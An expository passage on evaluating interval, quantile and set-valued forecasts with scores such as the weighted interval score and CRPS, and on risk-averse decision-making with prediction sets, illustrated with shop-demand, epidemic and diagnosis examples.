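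Because the penalty grows with distance, a few extreme outcomes can dominate the average. If a customer ordered 500 units, the interval 34 to 66 would score 8,712 that day, more than the shop's scores would normally total in six months. Such days are rare, so it can take a long record to tell which of two forecasters is better.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposes judging full distributions by the principle that they should be as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is, and one can measure it by the width of the forecast's intervals without knowing the outcomes. Calibration depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes.

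They illustrated the need for both with a simulation of 10,000 forecasts. Each outcome was the sum of a signal and some noise, both drawn from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The ideal forecaster knew the signal and reported the true distribution around it. The climatological forecaster ignored the signal and always reported the long-run distribution of outcomes. The unfocused forecaster mixed the true distribution with a copy shifted up or down by 1. The fourth forecaster, named after the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, picked at random from three faulty distributions: one too high, one too low and one too wide.

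| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 |

The standard calibration check, which looks at where outcomes fall within each forecast distribution, showed almost no difference between the four. Width separated them.

The principle depends on how strict the calibration requirement is. Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that if the requirement is strict enough, the sharpest forecaster that meets it is the ideal one. They also constructed forecasts that meet the usual calibration condition on average but have less spread than the true distributions. The battery and umbrella intervals with the smallest average width are a similar case.

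A second difficulty is that real forecasts are rarely calibrated exactly. Askanazi and colleagues examine a rule that discards every forecaster whose coverage falls short, then chooses the narrowest intervals among the rest. With a 90% target, the rule rejects a forecaster with 89.9% coverage and very narrow intervals in favor of one who reports 0 to 200 every day. If two forecasters both fall short, the rule cannot rank them. A proper score avoids these problems by penalizing miscalibration without disqualifying forecasters for it.

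### Why no score elicits the shortest interval

The interval score works only if forecasters know that they should report central intervals. Askanazi and colleagues consider someone who receives two series of 90% intervals and does not know which quantiles the forecasters meant to report. They want a score that one can calculate without knowing the true distribution, and whose average is lowest for the shortest interval with correct coverage. None of the popular scores they examined meets both conditions in general.

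When demand is lopsided, the interval score can favor the central interval over the shortest one. In the earlier example where regular customers always buy 40 units, the shortest 90% interval is 40 to 63 and the central one is 40.5 to 70. The average interval score, where lower is better, is 43.0 for the shortest interval and 39.7 for the central one. A forecaster who was asked for the shortest interval and supplied it would therefore score worse than one who supplied the central interval.

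Askanazi and colleagues give a more extreme case, with a 75% target and a lopsided distribution between 0 and 1. The shortest interval with the correct coverage has a width of 0.13 and an average score of 0.29. Another interval has a width of 0.19 and only 70% coverage, yet its average score is better, at 0.26, because its ends are closer to the quantiles that minimize the expected score.

Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, showed that the search for a better score is largely hopeless. They call a feature of a distribution elicitable if some score has its lowest average only for the correct report. Squared error does this for the mean, for example. Central intervals are elicitable too, but the shortest interval is not, at least for several broad classes of distributions.

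One of their examples, taken from earlier work, shows why. Suppose demand for a spare part has a 90% chance of being spread evenly between 0 and 10 units and a 10% chance of being spread evenly between 20 and 50. The shortest 90% interval is 0 to 10. In a second distribution, the 90% is spread evenly between 0 and 20 instead, so the shortest interval is 0 to 20. Now suppose a forecaster gives the first distribution a 99% chance of being right and the second a 1% chance. The range 0 to 10 then has a probability of 89.55%, just under the target, so the shortest interval jumps to 0 to 20, as it would even if the second distribution had only a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

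No average score can reproduce this jump. Under the first distribution, 0 to 10 must score strictly better than 0 to 20. The average score under a mixture is the weighted average of the scores under its two parts, so a tiny doubt changes each range's score only slightly. If the doubt is small enough, 0 to 10 still scores better, even though it is no longer the correct answer.

Brehmer and Gneiting proved similar results for less artificial distributions, including single-peaked distributions of counts, which are common in retail sales. They left open whether a suitable score exists when all the distributions are mixtures of normal curves.

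Another option is to fix the interval's width and ask for the position with the highest coverage. This position is elicitable, and essentially the only suitable score is whether the interval contains the outcome. A shop that wants the best 20-unit range can therefore compare forecasters by counting hits.

Askanazi and colleagues conclude that forecasters might do better to abandon intervals and report full distributions, for which proper scores exist. Brehmer and Gneiting agree that distributions are ideal, but recommend central intervals to those who want intervals. Their advice seems enough for most practical purposes, because whoever requests the forecasts can ask for the 5% and 95% quantiles. The objection still matters for density-based conformal sets, which are designed to be as small as possible. The interval score would penalise them because it is designed for central intervals.

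With small counts, even the central interval may not be unique. Suppose sales of 0, 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. The intervals 1 to 2 and 0 to 3 are both central 80% intervals, and both have an average score of 3, but the first covers 80% of outcomes and the second covers all of them.

### From several intervals to a full distribution

A forecaster who reports several central intervals and a median can receive a single score for all of them. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, define the weighted interval score as

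WIS = [½ × |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × Sₖ] / (K + ½),

where y is the outcome, m the median, K the number of intervals and Sₖ the interval score of the interval with nominal coverage 1 − αₖ. Suppose the shop reports a median of 50, a 50% interval of 43 to 57 and a 90% interval of 34 to 66, and demand turns out to be 70.

| Part of the forecast | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 50 | 20 | 0.5 | 10.0 |
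| 50% interval, 43 to 57 | 14 + 4 × 13 = 66 | 0.25 | 16.5 |
| 90% interval, 34 to 66 | 32 + 20 × 4 = 112 | 0.05 | 5.6 |

The contributions add up to 32.1, and dividing by 2.5 gives a WIS of 12.8 units. A point forecast of 50 would score 20, because the WIS of a point forecast is its absolute error. The intervals score better because they allowed for demand of 70. If demand were exactly 50, the intervals would score 2.0 and the point forecast would score zero.

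As the number of intervals grows, the WIS approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper score for a full distribution:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x, and 1{x ≥ y} is one if x is at least the actual outcome y and zero otherwise. The CRPS measures how far the forecast is from one that puts all its probability on the actual outcome.

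The WIS and the CRPS are both averages of quantile scores. The quantile score for a reported τ-quantile q is 2 × (1{y ≤ q} − τ) × (q − y). With the weights above, the WIS averages 2K + 1 of these scores, one for each end of the K intervals and one for the median. The CRPS averages them over all levels τ from 0 to 1. With evenly spaced levels, the WIS approaches the CRPS as intervals are added. For the shop's bell curve and a demand of 70, the WIS is 17.8 with one interval, 15.3 with nine and 14.7 with 49, and the CRPS is 14.5.

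Gneiting and colleagues give another formula for the CRPS that is easier to interpret. It is the average distance between the outcome and a random draw from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two such draws. For the shop, this is 20.2 − 5.6 = 14.5 units. The second term stops the score from favouring distributions that are too narrow. In the simulation with four forecasters, the CRPS ranged from 0.56 for the ideal forecaster to 0.78 for the climatological one, and it ranked the four in the same order as width did.

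The main alternative to the weighted interval score (WIS) is the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare the two scores using two forecasts of the number of hospital beds needed. The first forecast has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the second has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. If the hospital needs 190 beds, the logarithmic score is better for the first forecast, because its wider spread makes 190 slightly more probable. The WIS is better for the second, at 88 against 104, because its quantiles are closer to 190. The second forecast would have been more useful to a hospital that prepared for the 95% quantile, since it would have had 128 beds instead of 118.

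The logarithmic score suits cases where badly misjudging a single outcome would be very harmful, because it gives an infinite penalty when the forecast assigned zero probability to the outcome that occurred. But calculating it from a set of intervals requires guessing the shape of the tails beyond the widest interval.

### Scoring in epidemic forecasting hubs

The WIS came into wide use through forecasting hubs, which collect predictions of the same quantities from many research teams in one format. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run a flu forecasting contest called FluSight in every season since 2013 except 2020–21, according to *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025). In earlier seasons, teams gave probabilities for fixed ranges of flu activity, and the organisers scored them with versions of the logarithmic score.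 One version, used until 2018–19, was improper because it also gave credit for probability placed on ranges near the outcome.

Fixed ranges were impractical for COVID-19 because case numbers varied so much between places and over time. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub instead asked for 23 quantiles, which give a median and 11 central intervals with levels from 10% to 98%. FluSight used 23 quantiles and the WIS in the 2022–23 and 2023–24 seasons. The CDC published a combination of all the submissions as its official forecast.

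The WIS also shows why one model scores better than another, because it splits into a part for width, a part for outcomes below the intervals and a part for outcomes above them. Bracher and colleagues used this to compare two models from the 2016/17 flu season, KCDE and SARIMA. The models' one-week-ahead intervals were similarly wide, but outcomes fell outside SARIMA's more often and by larger amounts, so its average WIS was 0.35 percentage points, against 0.25 for KCDE. The 80% intervals contained 88% of outcomes for SARIMA and 100% for KCDE, so ranking the models by how close their coverage was to 80% would have favored SARIMA despite its worse WIS.

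Across 26 models from that season, the WIS and the CRPS agreed almost perfectly, so 23 quantiles were enough to represent the full distribution. The logarithmic score differed most from these two scores on two models that had fairly accurate medians but gave too little probability to extreme outcomes.

Cooke (2022), in *Comment on Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, objects to how the interval score, where lower is better, weighs width against misses. If an outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the intervals 0.05 to 0.95 and 0.1 to 1 have the same width and coverage, but their average scores are 0.95 and 1. Experts who may choose their own coverage level can also improve their scores by choosing a lower one. For the same outcome, a central 80% interval scores 0.90 on average and a central 2% interval scores 0.51.

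Neither point applies to the hub format, because it fixes the levels and requires specific quantiles, and 0.1 and 1 are not the 5% and 95% quantiles. Cooke's more general warning is harder to dismiss. If an expert gives heads a probability of one half on each of 100 tosses, the total score is the same for 100 heads as for 50, although 100 heads would show that the expert was wrong about the coin. An average score can rank forecasters without showing whether their stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so it makes sense to report coverage as well.

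*EpiFlow* (2026), which uses wastewater data to forecast disease, calls the weighted interval score (WIS) the field's "de facto standard" and reports coverage alongside it, as the share of locations whose outcome falls inside the interval on a given date. It also uses the relative WIS, a measure from the evaluation of COVID-19 hub submissions. This measure divides one model's average WIS by another's for each pair of models, then takes the geometric mean of each model's ratios. If a model's average WIS is 0.8 times one rival's and 0.9 times another's, the geometric mean of those two ratios is about 0.85.

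*A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) scores epidemic forecasts with the same 11 intervals as the COVID-19 hub, and adds a separate interval score at 80%. *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (2025) applies the WIS to an adjusted version of the hub's combined forecast, for 50 states from June 2021 to May 2023. The formula it gives divides by K + 1, whereas the equivalent formula of Bracher and colleagues divides by 2K + 1, so with 11 intervals (K = 11) its scores are 1.9 times as large for the same forecasts. This does not affect rankings within a study, but it can distort comparisons of scores between studies.

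The WIS is in the units of the forecast, so large states and severe weeks dominate the average. Bracher and colleagues defend this, arguing that predicting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a worse mistake than predicting 2 when 4 occur, even though the percentage error is the same.

### Scoring sets of labels

A score for a set of labels can use only the set's size and whether it contains the true label, because a miss has no measurable distance from the true label. Discounted accuracy, where higher is better, gives a set of m labels 1/m points if it contains the true label and zero otherwise.

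This discount never gives a forecaster a reason to report more than one label. The expected score of a set is the average of its labels' probabilities, which cannot exceed the largest of them. For the patient with probabilities of 88% for A, 10% for B and 2% for C, the set {A} has an expected score of 0.88 and {A, B} has 0.49.

*Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (2012) illustrates what discounted accuracy leaves out with an example of two doctors choosing between two equally likely diseases. One doctor guesses and scores either 1 or 0 at each visit, while the other always names both diseases and scores 0.5. Both have an expected discounted accuracy of 0.5, so a hospital paid in proportion to these scores has the same expected income from each. It may still prefer the second doctor because that income is certain.

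A utility function can represent this preference by raising the value of a correct pair from 0.5 to somewhere between 0.65 and 0.8, while keeping a correct single label at 1 and a miss at 0. A more cautious hospital would choose a higher value. At 0.65, the hospital is indifferent between a pair that certainly contains the illness and a single diagnosis with a 65% chance of being right. At 0.8, it wants an 80% chance before giving up the pair.

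The table shows the best set for each of three patients. If a quadratic curve passes through the fixed values, a correct set of three is worth 0.47 in the 0.65 version and 0.60 in the 0.8 version. Both values are too low to make {A, B, C} the best choice for any of these patients.

| Probabilities of A, B and C | Pair worth 0.5 | Pair worth 0.65 | Pair worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88%, 10%, 2% | {A} | {A} | {A} |
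| 70%, 25%, 5% | {A} | {A} | {A, B} |
| 49%, 49%, 2% | {A}, {B} or {A, B} | {A, B} | {A, B} |

For the second patient, {A} is worth 0.70. The set {A, B} has a 95% chance of being correct, so it is worth 0.62 to the less cautious hospital and 0.76 to the more cautious one.

These sets have no fixed coverage. The first patient gets {A}, which has an 88% chance of being right, whereas a 90% prediction set would also include B. *Reliable Part-of-Speech Tagging of Historical Corpora through Set-Valued Prediction* (2020) describes this approach as more flexible than conformal prediction, because each case gets the set with the best balance of size and confidence. However, there is no calibration step, so the quality of that balance depends on how accurate the model's probabilities are.

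Finding the best set is fast, even with many labels. Because the reward depends only on size, the best set of each size contains the most probable labels. With 1,000 labels, a program can sort them once by probability and compare 1,000 candidate sets instead of all 2¹⁰⁰⁰. *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026) uses this property to combine the predictions of several neural networks.

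The choice between 0.65, 0.8 and other values is up to whoever will use the sets. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) proposes two procedures for finding out how a particular user trades accuracy against informativeness. Whatever the value, the score still treats all errors alike, so leaving out meningitis is penalized no more than leaving out a cold. *Credal Model Averaging for classification* (2014) noted that there was no way to assess such sets when some errors are more serious than others. *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* similarly reports that no extension to unequal rewards was known to keep both the desirable properties of these scores and the fast computation.

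## Which form of forecast a decision needs

Many decisions need only part of a predictive distribution. The part needed depends on the available actions and how much the decision-maker values each outcome.

### When one or two numbers are enough

If the shop's cost is the squared gap between its forecast and actual demand, it needs only the mean. For any reported value a,

E[(Y − a)²] = Var(Y) + (μ − a)².

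The shop cannot change the variance, so it minimises the cost by reporting μ, whatever the shape of the distribution.

A stocking decision needs a quantile instead. Suppose the shop orders a perishable product the night before, earns 4 dollars on each unit it sells and loses 1 dollar on each unit left over. One more unit is worth ordering if the chance of selling it is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. The shop should order the 0.8-quantile of demand, which is about 58 units on its bell curve. In general, if a sale earns g and a leftover unit loses l, the right order is the g/(g + l) quantile.

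The mean and variance would not be enough to choose the best order. If regular customers always buy 40 units and passing trade follows the exponential distribution used earlier, demand has the same mean and variance as under the bell curve, but its 0.8-quantile is 56. A central 90% interval would not be enough either, unless a sale earned 19 times what a leftover unit loses. The best order would then be the 0.95-quantile, the interval's upper end.

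Some people judge a choice by its average loss plus a penalty for variance, E[L] + β Var(L), where L is the loss and β the size of the penalty. They need only the mean and variance of the loss. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control*, treat this as one member of a family of risk measures,

min over t of { t + E[ρ(L − t)] },

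where t is a reserve set aside in advance and ρ is a penalty on the gap between the actual loss and the reserve. Setting ρ(z) = z + βz² gives the mean-variance rule.

The rule can produce odd choices because it penalises good surprises as much as bad ones. With β = 0.3, an even chance of winning 10 dollars or nothing scores worse than getting nothing for certain. For someone who maximises expected utility, the mean and variance are enough to choose between options only under restrictive assumptions, for example that the results of every option follow a normal distribution.

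### Expected utility and calibrated probabilities

Suppose a doctor can treat a patient for A, treat for B, or use a broad treatment that works fairly well against both. The table gives the utility of each treatment, which is how good the result is from 0 to 10, and its expected utility for each of two patients.

| Treatment | If A | If B | If C | Expected, 88% A, 10% B, 2% C | Expected, 49% A, 49% B, 2% C |
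|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8.80 | 4.90 |
| For B | 2 | 10 | 0 | 2.76 | 5.88 |
| Broad | 7 | 7 | 3 | 6.92 | 6.92 |

A doctor who wants the best average result should treat the first patient for A and the second broadly. If C stays at 2%, treating for A is better once the probability of A exceeds 69.2%. Entropy would not be enough for this decision, because if A and B swapped probabilities, entropy would stay the same but the best treatment would be the one for B.

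If the forecasts are calibrated, choosing the treatment with the highest expected utility gives an average result at least as good as any other rule that uses only the forecast. Kiyani and colleagues cite this result as the decision-theoretic case for calibration, and Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* gives a short proof. Among all patients with the first patient's forecast, the three illnesses occur in exactly the forecast shares, so treating them all for A yields an average utility of 8.8, and any other treatment yields less. The same reasoning applies to every other forecast.

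One calibrated probability forecast can serve many users with different utilities. A surgeon and an insurer, for example, can each work out their own best action from the same probabilities. For numerical quantities such as demand, conformal predictive distributions can provide calibrated probabilities.

However, the result compares only rules that use the forecast, and the forecast may contain little information. The earlier clinic forecasts the same overall rates for every patient (60% A, 30% B and 10% C), so its best response is to give everyone broad treatment, which has an average utility of 6.6. A more informative model could raise that average without being better calibrated.

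Probabilities estimated from a few cases raise another problem. Simeone points out that when someone estimates the utility of an action from past frequencies, the true average falls short of the estimate about half the time, even in large samples. A more cautious doctor can consider every distribution close to the observed frequencies and choose the treatment whose expected utility is best under the least favourable one. For k illnesses and n past patients with the same profile, it is enough to consider distributions in which no event's probability differs from its observed frequency by more than

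r = √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

This range then includes the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose 44 of 50 such patients had A, 5 had B and 1 had C. With δ = 0.1, r is 0.21. Treating for A then has an expected utility of at least 6.7, and broad treatment at least 6.1, so the doctor should still treat for A. If the same percentages came from fewer than about 23 patients, broad treatment would be safer. The distributions within this range form a credal set, which protects the doctor against wrong probabilities, whereas a prediction set concerns the outcome for a single patient.

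### Value at risk and the max-min rule

Some people care more about the result they can count on than about the average result. The value at risk of an action is the highest utility that it reaches with probability at least 1 − α. (In finance, the term usually refers to losses.) For the first patient at the 90% level, treating for A has a value at risk of 0, because the treatment succeeds only 88% of the time. Treating for B has a value at risk of 2, and broad treatment has 7. A doctor who maximises value at risk therefore chooses broad treatment and gives up 1.88 units of expected utility. At the 85% level, treating for A has a value at risk of 10 and becomes the best choice.

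A doctor who has only the prediction set {A, B} can use the max-min rule and choose the action whose worst outcome within the set is best. The worst outcomes are 0 for treating for A, 2 for treating for B and 7 for broad treatment, so the doctor again chooses broad treatment. The second patient gets the same set and therefore the same treatment.

Kiyani and colleagues proved that someone who maximises value at risk loses nothing by using a prediction set and the max-min rule, provided that the set is well chosen. Simeone gives a short proof, based on an identity that holds for every action a with utility u(a, y):

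value at risk of a = max over C of [ min over y in C of u(a, y) ],

where C ranges over all sets with P(Y ∈ C) ≥ 1 − α.

- **The right side cannot be larger.** Take any such set C. Whenever it contains the true outcome, a yields at least its worst utility within C. This happens with probability at least 1 − α, so the value at risk is at least that worst utility.
- **The right side cannot be smaller.** Take the set of all outcomes for which a yields at least its value at risk. By definition, this set has probability at least 1 − α, and the worst utility within it is no lower than the value at risk.

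Since the two sides are equal for every action, the action with the highest value at risk is also the max-min choice for the best set. The first half of the proof applies to any set with enough coverage, so a poorly chosen set still gives a valid guarantee, though the guarantee may be weak.

The best set depends on the utilities. Suppose the broad treatment worked against A and C instead, with a utility of 7 for either and 3 for B. For the first patient, the set {A, C} has 90% coverage, and the max-min rule would guarantee a utility of 7 if the set contains the true condition. The set {A, B} has higher coverage (98%), but the rule would guarantee only 3.

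The best sets at different levels need not contain one another, as Kiyani and colleagues note. For example, a patient might have probabilities of 45% for A, 30% for B and 25% for C, with a fourth treatment available that yields a utility of 9 for B or C and 0 for A. The best set is then {A} at the 40% level, with a guaranteed utility of 10, and {B, C} at the 50% level, with a guaranteed utility of 9.

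The best set consists of the outcomes for which the best action does well enough, so a forecaster has to solve the decision problem before building it. This makes the theorem less surprising. A hospital could instead report "broad treatment, with a utility of at least 7 in 90% of cases". The set adds a list of the illnesses for which the treatment reaches that utility, and a doctor can check that list. But a doctor with different utilities may need a different set. Kiyani and colleagues leave open whether one report could serve many risk-averse users as calibrated probabilities serve those who maximise expected utility.

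In *Certified Decisions*, Andrews and Chen (2025) independently found a parallel result for confidence sets, which concern unknown parameters instead of future outcomes. They study recommendations that come with an upper limit on the loss that holds with probability at least 1 − α. They show that for any such recommendation, minimising the worst loss over some confidence set gives a limit at least as low. They acknowledge that the result doesn't identify which confidence set to use.

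In the diagnosis example, the treatment does not change which illness the patient has, but it would change an outcome such as recovery time. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the value-at-risk objective to cases where the action affects the outcome, with a guarantee about the outcome that follows the chosen action.

### Risk-Averse Calibration and its average guarantee

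The proof assumes that the doctor knows the true probabilities. When they are only estimates, the doctor can use Risk-Averse Calibration, the method that Kiyani and colleagues developed. For each patient, it uses a model's probabilities to find the best guaranteed utility at every level of coverage. It then sets one number, a price on coverage, using held-out data. If the new patient is exchangeable with the earlier ones, then

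P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where a(X) is the chosen treatment and ν(X) the utility promised to a patient with features X.

This guarantee is marginal, and the method aims to maximize the average promised utility, so it can give some patients less coverage than others. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have probabilities of 88%, 10% and 2%, and half have 49%, 49% and 2%. If every patient must have 90% coverage, everyone gets broad treatment and a promised utility of 7. If only the average must reach 90%, the hospital can treat the first group for A, with a promised utility of 10, and keep broad treatment for the second. The average promised utility then rises to 8.5. Coverage is 88% in the first group and 98% in the second, or 93% overall.

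The hospital can raise the average promise further, to about 8.7, by also treating one in eight patients in the second group for A and promising them 10. Average coverage is still 90%, but the treatment doesn't work for about half of these extra patients. Among everyone treated for A, only 84% get the promised result.

Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, address this problem by requiring the promise to hold with probability 1 − α among the patients who receive each treatment. Under this stricter requirement, prediction sets with the right coverage still lead to a safe policy, but not necessarily the best one. Because the sets determine who gets each treatment, they also determine which patients each guarantee must cover. Patients near the boundary between two treatments may therefore need larger sets or a cautious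 default.

Kiyani and colleagues tested Risk-Averse Calibration on chest X-rays labelled as normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 or lung opacity. The possible actions were no action, antibiotics, quarantine and further testing. They compared the method with a rule that chose the action with the highest expected utility under calibrated probabilities. The expected-utility rule had the highest average utility, but it chose no action for over 60% of patients with COVID-19. With α = 0.02, Risk-Averse Calibration reduced this to below 10%, while average utility fell by less than 5%.

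In a second test, the program decided whether to recommend films. Recommending a film had a utility of the viewer's rating minus 3, and not recommending it had a utility of zero. With α = 0.05, the method made 75% fewer recommendations of films that viewers had rated 1 or 2, but average utility fell by 15%.

These results don't show that maximising expected utility was a mistake. In the X-ray test, doing nothing had a utility of 10 for a healthy patient and 0 for one with COVID-19, while testing had utilities of 4 and 8. If those are the only two possible conditions, doing nothing has the highest expected utility once the probability that the patient is healthy exceeds 57%. A hospital that finds this unacceptable could lower the utility of missing COVID-19, which would also change which actions maximise expected utility. Value at risk is more useful to a hospital that wants to limit how often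 bad results occur, whatever the effect on average utility.

Zhu and colleagues used the same X-ray data with α = 0.05. Their method was the only one in the comparison that met the coverage target for every action. It chose quarantine for 2.7% of patients, whereas the other methods never did. Its promised utility was slightly lower than that of Risk-Averse Calibration.

The sets averaged 3.25 of the four labels with Risk-Averse Calibration and 3.37 with the new method. They are this large because they include every label for which the chosen action meets its guarantee, however improbable the label. They support a definite action, even though their size alone would make them look almost useless.

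### When a miss is very costly

Value at risk limits how often results are bad but not how bad they are. Suppose the broad treatment were dangerous for patients with C, so that its utility for them was −100 instead of 3. Its value at risk for the first patient would still be 7, and the max-min rule would still select it for the set {A, B}.

Value at risk can also discourage spreading risk, as Farzaneh and Simeone point out. Suppose two investments each have an independent 8% chance of losing 100 dollars and otherwise lose nothing. At the 90% level, each has a value at risk of zero. But someone who holds both has a 15.4% chance of losing at least 100 dollars, so the pair has a value at risk of 100 dollars.

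Conditional value at risk avoids both problems by averaging the results in the worst α share of cases. For the first patient with α = 0.1, the worst tenth of cases under the original broad treatment is the 2% with C and another 8% with a utility of 7, and their average utility is 6.2. Under the dangerous version the average is −14.4, so the doctor would avoid that treatment.

Conditional value at risk belongs to the same family as the mean-variance rule, with ρ(z) = max(z, 0)/α. Farzaneh and Simeone show that it also produces a prediction set, containing the outcomes whose loss is at most t. The max-min rule minimises the largest loss inside the set, but the best action for conditional value at risk minimises the average excess loss outside it. Finding that action requires probabilities for the outcomes outside the set, which the set alone does not provide.

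They compared the two goals in simulations of a base station aiming a radio beam at a phone whose estimated direction was 3 degrees off to one side or the other. With α = 0.3, the beam under the value-at-risk policy pointed near the middle until one side's probability reached 70%, then switched abruptly to that side. The conditional policy kept some protection against the less likely error.

In a second simulation, based on a model of Munich, the goal was to keep the average loss in the worst 20% of cases below 0.25. This average exceeded the limit in 53.4% of 500 trials with the value-at-risk method and in none with the conditional method. The value-at-risk method was designed for a different target, so this mainly shows that meeting one target does not ensure meeting the other.

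*Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* offers a rule for people who want the best average result but have only a set. It assumes that the outcome falls in the set with probability at least 1 − α and that the probabilities are otherwise as unfavourable as possible. If an action's worst result outside the set is worse than its worst result inside, its lowest possible expected utility is

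(1 − α) × worst utility inside + α × worst utility outside.

Otherwise, it is the worst utility inside the set. For the set {A, B} at 90%, the value is 0 for treating for A, 1.8 for treating for B and 6.6 for the original broad treatment. The value for the dangerous version of the broad treatment is −3.7, so treating for B becomes the best choice.

This rule accounts for the danger that the max-min rule leaves out, but it cannot recover the probabilities that the set omits. The first patient has an 88% chance of having A, and treating for A has an expected utility of 8.8, compared with 2.76 for treating for B.

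The paper tested the rule on the same X-ray data, together with prediction sets designed for it. With the original utilities, the method performed much like Risk-Averse Calibration, with fewer critical mistakes but a slightly higher average loss. When the losses from severe mistakes were ten times as large, Risk-Averse Calibration did much worse at higher values of α. The new method remained stable, almost eliminated critical mistakes and had nearly as low an average loss as the expected-utility rule. The method's theory assumes coverage for every kind of patient, but the sets in the experiments had only marginal coverage.

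### Acting on a set designed by someone else

A doctor may receive a prediction set without a rule for using it, from a forecaster who may not have known the doctor's utilities. Hullman and colleagues argue that this is a basic weakness of sets as advice. Someone who wants the best average result knows how to use calibrated probabilities, but a coverage guarantee doesn't lead to an equally clear choice. They formalise several strategies people might follow, including checking their own judgment against the set, considering only its members, treating the members as equally likely, and guarding against the worst one.

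Suppose the doctor's own view of both patients, before seeing the set {A, B}, is 50% A, 20% B and 30% C. With the original utilities, the strategies lead to these choices:

| Strategy | Use of {A, B} | Treatment | Average utility, both patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify | The doctor suspects A, and A is in the set | For A | 6.85 |
| Constrain | Rule out C and rescale to 71% A, 29% B | For A | 6.85 |
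| Spread belief evenly | 50% A, 50% B | Broad | 6.92 |
| Guard against the worst | Compare the worst results for A and B | Broad | 6.92 |

The averages use the patients' true probabilities. A doctor who knew them would treat the first patient for A and the second broadly, for an average of 7.86. None of the four strategies can reach that average, because both patients get the same set and therefore the same treatment.

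The constrain strategy also treats a 90% set as if it were certain to contain the true diagnosis. If the doctor kept a 10% probability for C and divided the rest between A and B in the same proportions, treating for A would have an expected utility of 6.4 and broad treatment 6.6, so the doctor would choose broad treatment instead.

Rules now exist for people who want the best average result and have only a prediction set. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* gives them a worst-case rule for acting on any set. Andrews and Chen show how a guarantee can help someone decide whether to follow advice. Suppose losses are between 0 and 1, a default action has a known loss c, and the advice comes with a limit that its loss exceeds with probability at most α. Someone who follows the advice only when that limit is at most c has an expected loss of at most c + α(1 − c).

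For example, suppose referring a patient to a specialist has a guaranteed utility of 6, which is a loss of 0.4 on this scale. A doctor who accepts a 90% guarantee only when it is for a utility of at least 6 has an expected loss of at most 0.46, or an expected utility of at least 5.4. These replies answer the objection that no principled rule exists. But they protect against the least favourable case, so they are no substitute for good probabilities when those are available.

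Hullman and colleagues also warn that people may think coverage applies to the individual case in front of them. *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) calls it a misconception that conformal prediction gives individualised uncertainty. A doctor might read a 90% set as a 90% chance that this patient has one of the listed illnesses. But in the earlier example of uneven coverage, the chance was 95% for younger patients and 70% for older ones.

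Calibrating separately for age groups or for actions can narrow this gap. Calibrated probabilities are also averages, but only over patients with the same forecast, so they may be closer to the individual patient's risk. How close depends on how informative the model is.

Private information is harder to deal with. Suppose the doctor notices a rash that the model has no record of, and that is 50 times as common with C as with A or B. Given a 2% probability of C, the doctor can update it with Bayes' rule:

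(0.02 × 50) / (0.02 × 50 + 0.98) = 51%.

A doctor who has only the set {A, B} has no starting probability for C to update after seeing the rash. If C's probability was 0.1% before the rash, it is now about 5%, and if it was 10%, it is now about 85%. These figures assume that, among patients with a given illness, the rash is unrelated to the symptoms the model used. The 90% guarantee does not apply to patients with this rash as a group, and a doctor who considers only the illnesses in the set would rule out C, which may be the most likely illness.

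A hospital could start recording the rash and calibrate the sets separately for patients who have it, but then the rash would no longer be something only the doctor knows. Calibrated probabilities also stop being calibrated once the doctor has information the model lacks, but the doctor can update them. Reporting nested sets at several levels would help because they give rough probabilities, which the doctor can update too.

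The objection about private information matters less when a program acts on the set without a person. *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (2024) mentions such uses and argues that a set's value depends on the decision, how the set was built and how someone would decide without it. If the doctor saw only the most probable label and treated for it, the average utility for the two patients would be 6.85 or 7.34, depending on whether the model chose A or B for the second. With {A, B} and the max-min rule, the average is 6.92, so the set may not improve the average. But it guarantees each patient a utility of 7 at the 90% level, whereas treating for the most probable label guarantees at most 2.

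## Intervals stated by people and by language models

Conformal prediction needs past cases with known outcomes, and many forecasters have none. A shop buyer ordering a new product may instead state, with 90% confidence, that daily demand will be between 42 and 58 units. The only way to check the 90% is to collect many such intervals and count how many contain the actual value. Psychologists have made these counts for decades, and researchers now make them for language models.

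### How often people's intervals contain the truth

Researchers usually test people's intervals with general-knowledge questions that have numerical answers. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, Soll and Klayman (2004) asked people questions such as when a hot-air balloon first flew. People gave a low and a high estimate that they were X% sure the answer lay between. The answer fell inside much less than X% of the time. Moore and Healy, in *Trouble With Overconfidence*, call this overprecision and report that 90% intervals contain the answer less than half the time.

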